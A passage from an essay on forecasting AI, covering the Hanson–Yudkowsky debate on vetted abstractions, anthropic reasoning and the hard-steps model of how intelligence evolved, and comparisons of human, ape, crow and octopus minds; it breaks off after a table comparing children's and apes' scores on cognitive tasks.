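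Even a forecaster who has the right abstraction may not know how to apply it. Yudkowsky complained that the roboticist Hans Moravec, in a 1988 book, had written a great deal about how much computing power the brain uses and much less about whether an AI would need the same amount. Yudkowsky also said that Moravec's calculations had put the arrival of AI at about 2008, but a reader checked the book and found that Moravec's estimate was forty years, which would be 2028.

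### How much vetting is enough?

Yudkowsky then asked Hanson which vetted abstractions he would use to predict Moore's law if the researchers ran on computers. Hanson pointed to an early paper of his own, based on a simple model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky read it and found nothing about minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it stopped counting as vetted. He argued that Hanson should state any criterion he had and apply it to both of them, because otherwise Hanson could call a theory unvetted whenever he disliked its conclusion.

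Hanson answered that the simplest economic models treat labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky replied with the software development saying that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. A hundred times as many researchers will not achieve as much as the same researchers given a hundred times as long, because each discovery builds on the last. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently.

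He returned to the point after reading a draft of the 2013 paper. He wrote that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible, because every model leaves out important things. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought that the omissions here all biased the prediction in the same direction. Faster, larger and better-designed minds should each make growth faster, so a model that only counted minds would underestimate growth. This seems to be the strongest use of a weak inside view in the debate, because it needs no figures and anyone who disagrees has to name something that would slow growth.

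A reader asked why anyone needed a rule about vetting, since someone unsure which model is right can use Bayesian reasoning to take a weighted average of the candidates. The reader suspected that academics insist on vetted models to stop people from picking whichever model gives an emotionally compelling prediction. If so, the reader argued, Hanson should say what errors he expected from someone who broke the rule, instead of repeatedly pointing out that Yudkowsky had broken it.

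Hanson replied that an abstraction can be more or less vetted, and that a new use can be nearer to or farther from the cases where it was vetted. He didn't rule out unvetted ideas, but wanted people's confidence to reflect both the vetting and the distance. This is sensible, but it concedes more than *Test Near, Apply Far* seemed to. It gives an untested theory some weight, and the two men now disagree about how much.

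In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson described how to vet an idea. One can check its abstract claims against examples, look for patterns in examples and see which abstractions fit, or compare the implications of two abstractions that cover the same ground. He added that there is "no general answer", since each academic field has its own tests. His main criticism of AI risk discussions was that people trust abstractions that nobody has tested enough.

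A commenter pointed out that respected scholars also ran medicine before the twentieth century and physics before the seventeenth, and got most things wrong. Both fields improved when people tied their ideas to experiments or proofs that did not depend on fashion. So an abstraction is not trustworthy just because many researchers have spent years on it. Growth economists do check their ideas against figures, but those figures come from economies in which people do the thinking.

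### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, explained that he tried to keep his untested reasoning under control by preferring conclusions he could reach by several separate routes, so that he would be right if any one of them held. If three independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 49 percent.

Suppose instead that all three routes need the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one holds falls to 39 percent. If either all three hold or none does, it is only 20 percent. Yudkowsky briefly summarised three of his reasons for expecting a rapid rise in AI capability, and two of them rest on the same comparison between humans and chimpanzees. One commenter complained that he kept arguing that an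 explosion was possible while implying that it was inevitable.

Yudkowsky also used what he called *antipredictions*, which sound like bold predictions but only correct a mistaken assumption. For example, a man interviewed about a new lottery put his chance of winning at fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. Telling him that he will lose only corrects his mistake of giving one combination of balls the same chance as all the others together. Yudkowsky thought that "aliens won't have a sense of humour" likewise sounds like a specific claim only because every mind we know has one. A commenter replied that useful traits can evolve more than once, so humour in an alien might not be so unlikely.

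Yudkowsky applied the idea to the speed of an intelligence explosion. A processor that performs two billion operations a second takes about six days to perform 10^15 of them and about 160 years to perform 10^19. He argued that the range between 10^15 and 10^19 is not very wide, so an AI that improves explosively at all will probably do it in less than a week or more than a century. He rightly called this a "pretty naive" version of the argument.

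A lottery machine makes each ball equally likely, but nothing comparable makes each power of ten equally likely here. Yudkowsky mentions a scale from the Planck time, an extremely small unit used in physics, to the age of the universe. That scale covers about 61 powers of ten, so his four powers of ten make up about 7 percent of it. On a scale from one second to ten thousand years, they make up about a third. The forecaster has to choose the scale, which raises much the same problem as choosing a reference class.

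Finally, he tested the strength of his predictions by asking himself three questions:

- What do I think I know, and why do I think I know it?
- How worried am I that I will have to write an excuse when it turns out otherwise?
- How indignant would I be if nature ignored my argument and said "So what?"

For the last question, he said he would be indignant if, for example, Mars started orbiting the Sun in squares or banks charged negative interest on loans. He thought the second example was somewhat less extreme.

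A commenter immediately replied that this had already happened, at least briefly, and linked to a New York Times markets report from December 2008. A clearer case came in August 2019, when Jyske Bank, Denmark's third-largest bank, offered ten-year mortgages at minus 0.5 percent. Borrowers still made monthly payments, but their balance fell by more than they paid (Tidey, *Need a cheap mortgage rate?*, 2019). A manager at the bank called it a first for Danish mortgage institutions (Mortgage Solutions, *Danish bank to offer negative interest rate on 10 year fix mortgage*, 2019).

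The bank could do this because it could itself borrow from institutional investors at a negative rate, according to Business Insider's *Jyske Bank has debuted the world's first negative interest rate mortgage*. Fees probably left borrowers repaying slightly more than they had borrowed, so a strict reader could say that the supposedly impossible event had only partly happened. But Yudkowsky had named interest, and the interest was negative. The bank's housing economist, Mikkel Høegh, told Business Insider that a few months earlier he and his colleagues would have called it impossible too.

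It would be unfair to make too much of one illustration, especially since Yudkowsky was not forecasting interest rates, but the way it failed is instructive. We expect interest to be positive because a lender can keep the money instead of paying someone to take it. That reason was good enough until conditions changed and large investors were willing to pay to lend. Yudkowsky had treated a regularity of ordinary banking as nearly as reliable as a planet's orbit, which is close to the mistake he warned about with Moore's law. His indignation would show how confident he was, but to find out whether that confidence was justified, he would have to write down many such expectations and count how many held.

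### Ngo's question

By 2017 Yudkowsky was asking for something similar. When colleagues planned to test an AI idea by writing code, he wanted to see the code before he knew the results, so that he could predict them. He wanted to find out whether he was any good at predicting, and he worried that people would otherwise take a result he had expected all along as evidence against him. To his surprise, his colleagues resisted, and he came to suspect that they thought having a theory meant ignoring the experiment.

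Yudkowsky told a similar story about a startup founder who wanted to show users an early version of a product as soon as possible. He predicted that they would not want it, because it was not the best tool for anything they were trying to do. The founder thought that only users could settle that, and was disheartened when they turned the product down. Yudkowsky warned that his versions of these conversations were unfair and biased. He also accepted the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts who rely on one big theory forecast worse on average. Many people cling to such a theory after it has failed. But a person without a theory has nothing to test, and Yudkowsky thought that she learns less from each result.

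This is close to what Hanson had been recommending, since an experiment that someone will run next week is about as near as a test can be.

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed this question in a long text chat in 2021. Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to solve many new kinds of problem would work roughly as *expected utility theory* describes, and his fears about AI rested partly on that belief. The theory describes an agent that chooses between plans by multiplying how much it wants each possible outcome by how likely that outcome is. Ngo wanted to know what supported the theory as an account of intelligent agents, and he asked which successful predictions people had made with it.

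Yudkowsky replied that the theory made few predictions that people had not already made from common sense. It implies that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. It also implies that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making it. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. Everyone already knew that, but it could have been false, and he thought it should count in the theory's favour.

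Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence, but he worried that people, including some cleverer than either of them, have often been badly wrong about how well a theory fits facts they already had. He thought that asking for new predictions was about the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to turn out useful in unexpected places. He said probability theory had done so, and gave as examples most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him.

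He then said that we have only two major cases of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans. In his view, we can either reason carefully about what theories imply for those two, or claim to be too modest for that and rely on unstated theories instead. Ngo thought that having only two cases made things worse. If the theory described intelligent agents, he argued, somebody should have used it to discover something new about the two we have.

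Yudkowsky said he would love to have detailed predictions that experiments had confirmed, but that without them he lowered his confidence and carried on. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who does better to work out roughly where north is than to talk about needing a map. He added that political superforecasters, selected for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments, predict murkier subjects well, often without a clearly stated theory.

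That comparison helps Ngo more than it helps Yudkowsky. We trust superforecasters even without a tested theory because somebody has scored hundreds of their predictions. Yudkowsky did offer one prediction that people could check in advance. He predicted that if developers train a large neural network until it can solve many new problems, the network will tend to weigh outcomes by value and probability when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans.

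### What each side has to concede

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how he would have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested before humans appeared. Hanson conceded that it was very hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some observers might well not have had enough to do a decent job. His rule of relying on tested abstractions therefore protects people from bad theories but leaves them unprepared for some real events. Anyone who applies growth economics to an economy run by machines is also making a causal claim, that whatever made the abstractions work for human workers will still be there when the workers are not human. Testing the abstractions on human economies cannot test that claim.

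In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded a gap in his 2008 argument about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. He had not considered how far AI might get without it, simply because developers trained systems with far more computing power. He called this a correct argument about the wrong subject, and he still believed that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself explosively. Ngo replied that the argument had an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along and make it less relevant, and that with this premise included the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises out loud.

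Stating the premise explicitly does not make it easier to support. A forecaster can weigh only the causes she has thought of, and even if they all point the same way, one she has missed may take effect first. She should reserve some probability for that, but she cannot work out how much from her theory.

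## What can be inferred from the single evolution of human intelligence?

Many people who expect engineers to build human-level AI point out that evolution has already produced human intelligence without aiming at it. Hans Moravec compared this with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anybody built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too, before long.

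Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that anyone making this argument must also infer that human intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce, that engineers will therefore not find it extremely hard either, and that they will probably succeed fairly soon.

The evolution of human intelligence on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence evolves easily. There may be a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life produce something like us. Or the path may require so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. In both cases, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where evolution failed have no one to notice. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave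 anyone to observe them.

Laplace's rule of succession is meant for trials that an observer could have seen fail, so it doesn't suit the evolution of intelligence on Earth. If intelligence hadn't evolved here, nobody would have been here to observe the failure. A forecaster who applied the rule anyway, counting Earth as one trial with one success, would get two chances in three that the next similar planet will produce intelligence.

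### Two ways to count observers

Suppose a universe has 10^12 habitable planets, and two hypotheses about how often intelligence arises seem equally likely at the start. On the easy hypothesis, it arises on one planet in ten, so 100 billion planets are inhabited. On the hard hypothesis, it arises on one in a billion, so 1,000 are. For simplicity, every inhabited planet has the same number of observers. Philosophers disagree about which hypothesis, if either, an observer should favor if she knows only that intelligence arose on her planet.

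The *self-sampling assumption* holds that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. If that class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where intelligence arose, whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely. An observer's evidence that intelligence evolved on her planet therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence does not change even odds between them.

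Under the *self-indication assumption*, an observer's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. The easy hypothesis has 10^11 inhabited planets and the hard one has 10^3, so even odds become 100 million to 1 in favour of the easy hypothesis.

The imaginary universe is large enough that observers would almost certainly exist under either hypothesis. If intelligence arose on only one planet in 10^15, that universe would have about a one in a thousand chance of containing any observers, so the existence of even one would be evidence against that hypothesis. A rate like one in 10^1000 is therefore a serious possibility only if the universe is unimaginably larger than the part we can see.

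Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to compare the two assumptions. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

| | Before you learn your room number | After you find it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads favoured 100 to 1 |
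| Self-indication | Tails favoured 100 to 1 | Heads and tails equally likely |

With self-sampling, finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms favors heads, because everybody would be in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent would be after tails. With self-indication, this shift toward heads exactly cancels the earlier preference for tails.

Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Self-sampling depends on the choice of reference class, so it has the same problem as the example of the hiker and the bear. If the class contains only people who already know they are in the first ten rooms, learning the room number changes nothing.

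Self-indication allows people to draw strong conclusions from very little evidence. Suppose the biological evidence favoured the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. According to Shulman and Bostrom, someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easier to evolve than that. She should also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like her, if she initially gave that any chance of being true. But she should not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because humans arose late on an old planet and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, fewer observers would be in that position.

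Another objection leads to the same ratio of 100 million to 1. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes a dispute about whether life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily. The physicist Brandon Carter had argued that it is not, since we were bound to find life here. Whitmire replied that we should judge old evidence as if nobody had seen it yet. In the toy case, the chance that Earth in particular would produce intelligence is one in ten on the easy hypothesis and one in a billion on the hard one, which gives the 100 million to 1. This would be right if someone had picked out Earth before knowing how it would turn out, but nobody did, and Carter's supporters can say that we picked it only because we live here.

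The latest proposal, in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), is to multiply the chance that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the chance that a random draw from all observers would select that person. In the toy case, the easy hypothesis makes the first chance 10^8 times larger and the second 10^8 times smaller, so even odds again stay even.

They also show how much we can learn from a single case when there is no such cancellation. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and has spent her life in a prison cell, never learning the population of any country. She starts by treating every split of people between Wales and the United States as equally likely, which gives Wales an even chance of having more people. Learning that she was born in Wales raises that chance to three in four. Her birthplace is informative because she could have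 found herself American, whereas she could not have found herself on a planet with no observers.

Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right, so it makes sense to look for evidence that would still count under the self-sampling assumption. Evolutionary history provides two kinds of such evidence, which are when events happened and which events happened more than once.

### The hard-steps model

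Carter noticed in 1983 that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of some ten billion years. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the rate at which a star burns its fuel, so he thought it unlikely in advance that intelligence usually takes about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took much more, most planets would run out of time, and on the few where intelligence evolved before the star died, it would probably appear rather late. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star allows and is very rare.

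*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends the premise that unrelated timescales seldom coincide. Only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, or 1.3 percent, are within a factor of ten of one year. But half-lives span a huge range. Nobody knows the range of times that intelligence could take to evolve, and a narrower range would make a coincidence less surprising. Yudkowsky's argument about the length of an intelligence explosion had the same weakness.

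Carter's model divides the path to intelligence into steps. A step is hard if its average waiting time is longer than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but counts as hard in a dozen.

Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, and consider only the planets that succeed. If there was one hard step, it is about equally likely to have happened at any moment, so on average it comes halfway through. If there were two, the chance of fitting both into the first half of the period is only a quarter of the chance of fitting them into the whole, so success tends to come later. In general, the chance of finishing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. The average finishing time among the successes is then *nT*/(*n* + 1), which leaves

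unused time = *T* / (*n* + 1)

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it too hot for complex life in about another billion. So *T* is 5.5 billion years, the unused time is 1 billion, and *n* + 1 is 5.5. The model suggests between four and five hard steps.

The formula does not include the difficulty of the steps. Shulman and Bostrom explain why with an example from Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three harder ones all take roughly the same time, because each had to open unusually fast. Even if one lock normally took a million years, its average time among the successes would be 0.2 or 0.3 hours. So we can estimate how many hard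 locks there were without knowing how rare success is.

The estimate of *n* is also loose because it comes from a single unused period. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 21 percent of successful planets would finish with at least 1.1 billion years to spare, as Earth may have done, so seven is quite possible. With a hundred hard steps, the share falls to about two in ten billion, which makes a long series of lucky accidents look very unlikely.

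This result bears on human brains in particular. If there were five hard steps and the last has just happened, the other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step happened in that time. Even one would be enough to make human intelligence extremely rare.

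### How rare, and who decides?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, also tried to estimate how difficult the steps were. They used dates for up to four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. For each, they considered average waiting times from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, and began by giving every power of ten in that range the same probability. They then used the dates to update these probabilities, correcting for the selection effect.

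The table gives the probability that intelligence has more than a 1 percent chance of arising on a planet like Earth while it stays habitable.

| Transitions included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, cells with nuclei, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, cells with nuclei, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

The dates are strong evidence against fast transitions. If cells with nuclei usually appeared within ten million years of the first life, they would hardly ever take two billion. But the dates can't distinguish slow transitions from extremely slow ones, because whether the average wait is a trillion years or a million times longer, observers exist only on planets where the transition came unusually early.

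The result therefore depends heavily on the forecaster's starting range. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed average waits of up to ten billion billion years. They calculate that, with three transitions, this limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years before even a tenth of the probability went to rates that give intelligence a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider such a low limit unreasonable because some transitions may have needed a rare combination of many elements. For example, they note that a protein of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, far too many to search at random. But proteins typically fold within seconds, because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably. Nobody knows whether the first cells had an equally good shortcut.

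The dates support the claim that these transitions were not quick and automatic, if their chances stayed constant over time. The much stronger claim that we may be alone in the observable universe depends on a theory about how improbable biological accidents can be. It also depends on rejecting self-indication, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that accepting it would reverse their result.

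### Did the clock start late?

The chance of each evolutionary transition leading to human intelligence may not have stayed constant. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue that each transition may have been likely once the environment allowed it, and that the environment took billions of years to change.

The main example is oxygen. Judging from the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 percent of its history. Animals and cells with nuclei also need some oxygen, and there was almost none until 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago. On this account, intelligence evolved late because Earth took a long time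 to become suitable for it.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the transitions really happened only once. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because one of their ancestors absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would almost certainly never have found out. In other cases, the first organisms to make a transition may have taken all the available space and prevented others from repeating it.

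Carter had considered oxygen in 2007 and replied that living things produced it, so its late rise might itself have resulted from a hard step. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis existed, the rise may have been only a matter of time. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a position between them, keeping the hard steps but allowing for long, predictable delays after them. He puts these delays at about half a billion years after photosynthesis began to produce oxygen and more than a billion after cells with nuclei appeared. This lowers his estimate to two or three hard steps.

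The result of Carter's formula depends heavily on which time period each view counts. The last two rows are rough calculations from the dates above.

| Time available for hard steps | Total, in billions of years | Unused | Implied number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life of the Sun | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Until Earth becomes too hot | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| The same, less 1.5 billion years of delays | 4 | 1 | 3 |
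| From the rise of oxygen to near its present level | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The last row covers only the period after oxygen arrived. A result below one means the timing gives no reason to suppose that period included a hard step, although it could still have included one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the last two transitions could not occur before oxygen arrived. Fast rates became more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the probability was still on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in 10^12, again partly because their starting range contained so many slow rates.

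Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have refuted it. Astronomers may be able to choose between the two by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. Watson expects them to find some atmospheres like the early Earth's, but probably none rich in oxygen. If the environment simply takes time to change, as under the alternative, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be less rare. Either finding would add cases to what is now a sample of one.

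### Octopuses, crows and the last step

A second case would help far more than a better date for the first. If biologists found a form of life on Earth unrelated to all the others, they could rule out that life is astronomically unlikely to start. Nobody has found a second species with human abilities, but several animals have independently evolved part of the way toward them.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Dolphins and other cetaceans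 are also highly intelligent, though they may lack the limbs to do much with tools.

The selection effect largely doesn't apply to animals such as crows and octopuses. We were bound to find that our own ancestors had become intelligent, but not that we shared a planet with clever octopuses. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, the use of echoes to find objects. If we initially thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers or on only 1 percent of them, finding it on Earth would favour the first possibility by 100 to 1. By the same reasoning, crows and octopuses are good evidence that evolving fairly complex learning from a simple nervous system is not extremely hard.

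Octopuses, crows and humans are not fully independent cases of intelligence evolving, because they all descend from the same wormlike animal. Eyes have evolved perhaps forty times, but all of them use a family of proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had, so the count may overstate how easily eyes evolve from scratch. That ancestor may also have had a feature in its nerve cells that was equally useful for evolving intelligence, and that feature may have been extraordinarily unlikely to arise. If so, intelligence in all three animals depended on the same unlikely event.

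An octopus brain also may not resemble an early version of ours in the ways that would let it evolve general intelligence. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but making it bigger would not turn it into a general intelligence. Crow intelligence may have a similar limit.

In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman lists three explanations for what we see, all of which fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm. The last stretch, from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee to that of a human, may be a hard step. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible brain.

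The absence of a second technological species on Earth is weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution toward human intelligence was hard. Humans are already the dominant tool users and have driven many other species to extinction, though researchers still debate whether the Neanderthals were among them. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, nearly all such species will be alone on their planets, however easy the last stretch is.

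Biologists also disagree about how the step to human intelligence happened. Some think language appeared suddenly through an unlikely combination of genetic changes, while others think natural selection built it gradually, as it did the eye. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as a possible bottleneck alongside the genetic code. Mills and colleagues, by contrast, cite a comparative study that found no higher human mental ability without some precursor in other animals. This makes it less likely that human intelligence came from a single new ability, but the combination of abilities could still have been hard to reach.

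### From evolving a mind to building one

Moravec's comparison with flight now looks weaker than it did at first, because human-level intelligence has appeared only once. Flight evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, which showed that it did not depend on one extraordinary accident.

The single evolution of human intelligence proves that a physical system can do science and that a process without foresight can produce such a system. This refutes the claim that intelligence needs something no mechanism could supply. It also gives engineers a method they could try, which is to simulate on a computer the evolutionary process that has produced intelligence at least once.

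Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25 and estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of that neural activity in one year. Depending on how much detail each neuron needs, they got between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, although the inputs they list put the lower end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16. Computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, so another century at that pace would bring the fastest supercomputer to about 10^31.

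Engineers could search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did, since most natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing requirement by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. The calculation also assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. If intelligence arises on only one planet in a billion, engineers relying on the same process would have to run the whole simulation about a billion times, which adds nine powers of ten.

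Engineers may not need to copy evolution. But anyone who expects them to find a quicker way to create intelligence has to give reasons from outside the evolutionary argument, such as their record on other difficult problems. Shulman and Bostrom add that if we were confident enough in engineers, we would not need the evolutionary argument, because we would expect them to solve even problems that evolution had failed to solve on nearly every planet.

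The argument gives even less support for a date. Evolution took 4.5 billion years to reach humans, and about 6 million to get there from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. If any of the steps were hard, these figures are a poor guide to how long evolution usually takes, just as the successful lock-picker's times don't show which lock normally takes a million years. The figures also contain no information about how engineers work. When Chalmers adds "before long", he needs other evidence, such as the recent growth of computing power.

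## Why does the human case support rival theories about AI?

Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have not. Everyone in the debate about AI accepts this, and people cite it to support opposite expectations. Philosophers of science call this problem *underdetermination*, which occurs when several theories fit the same evidence but predict different things elsewhere. Yudkowsky's essay "Underconstrained Abstractions" had identified the same problem in Moore's law. With human evolution, the problem affects arguments about both how suddenly AI will improve and whether a trained AI will want what its developers trained it to want.

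### Falling up the stairs

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky offered what he called an unoriginal guess about how humans pulled ahead. Chimpanzees can predict to some extent what other chimpanzees will do. In our ancestors, he suggested, this skill led to better models of themselves, then to language, and then to politics. Politics rewarded people for outwitting each other, and eventually people began to prefer witty mates. He called such a sequence a *cascade*. Each improvement happened to put another within easy reach, so natural selection working at a steady pace produced what looks from a distance like a jump.

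He read later history the same way. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. If AI research follows a similar sequence, with each advance leading to the next, a very fast rise could follow years of modest progress.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had a sample size of one, that evolution works very differently from human thought, and that fossils hardly show what happened in what order. He ended his list of causes with "or something", which makes the account hard to test, since almost any order of events could count as a cascade. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* has a more careful version, in which the brain grew through many cycles that reinforced each other, some in the body's metabolism and others across generations. It names more of the mechanisms but gives no reason to expect the same cycles in a machine.

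### What a fourfold brain can show

Yudkowsky also argued from brain size, saying that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. The ratio is about right. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel puts the human brain at about 1.5 kilograms and the chimpanzee's at about 400 grams, a ratio of 3.75. If such a small increase accompanied such a large gain in ability, perhaps intelligence can keep rising without enormous increases in hardware.

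Hanson replied that a factor of four was far too small to show that natural selection had avoided diminishing returns. A toy calculation supports him. Suppose we score chimpanzees at 1 and humans at 3 on an invented scale of ability, and attribute the whole difference to brain size. At least three curves relating ability to brain size pass through both points.

| How ability depends on brain size | Chimpanzee | Human (4 times the size) | A brain 16 times the size |
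|---|---|---|---|
| Each added unit of brain helps equally | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Each doubling helps equally | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Only crossing one threshold helps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Brain size probably does not explain the whole difference. By 2013 Yudkowsky thought most of it lay in how the two brains work. He argued that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, our ancestors would have become human much sooner. He then drew a weaker conclusion from the size ratio, that human intelligence did not need a brain a hundred times larger.

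His argument from energy is better. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, selection should shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. But over millions of years our ancestors' brains grew, much as people may buy more light when lamps become cheaper to run. Extra thinking must therefore have remained worth the energy it used as brains became more efficient.

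This is more informative than the ratio because it uses the direction of change over the whole period. However, natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and someone who outwits a rival may have more children without being any better at algebra. The growth also seems to have stopped. Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and infers that selection has not strongly favoured bigger brains in recent times. Either difficult births or diminishing returns could explain that.

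### A larger primate brain

Herculano-Houzel doubts that the human brain is an exception among primates. Her laboratory dissolves brain tissue into a soup and counts the cell nuclei in it. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large. Among primates it is only 10 or 11 times as large, so a big primate brain holds far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size would. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect in a primate brain as heavy as ours. She argues that we think better than other primates because we have more neurons, and that our ancestors had enough energy to support them because cooking let them get more from their food.

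The elephant was a good test, because its brain is about three times as heavy as ours. In *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, Herculano-Houzel said her team had predicted that an elephant brain would contain fewer neurons than a human brain. It contained 257 billion, three times as many. But 98 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement and may need so many neurons to steer the trunk. She concluded that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, is what limits thinking.

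A theory should lose some credit when its author narrows it after a surprise like this. This one should regain some, because *The elephant brain in numbers* reports only 5.6 billion neurons in the elephant's cortex and notes that earlier work had predicted far fewer there than in the human cortex. The same paper puts the chimpanzee's cortex at about 8 billion neurons. The human cortex has about 19 percent of our 86 billion neurons, or 16 billion, which is only twice as many as the chimpanzee's. So even the "four" in Yudkowsky's argument depends on what one counts.

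### Children and apes

A cultural account gives less credit to individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are unusually ready to copy each other, even when they do not understand why a technique works. Knowledge can then build up over generations until a group has techniques that none of its members could have invented alone.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested a version of this idea. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, children who have not yet been to school should do better than apes on social tasks and about as well on physical ones.

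The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total, spread over several days. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, or working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

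| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
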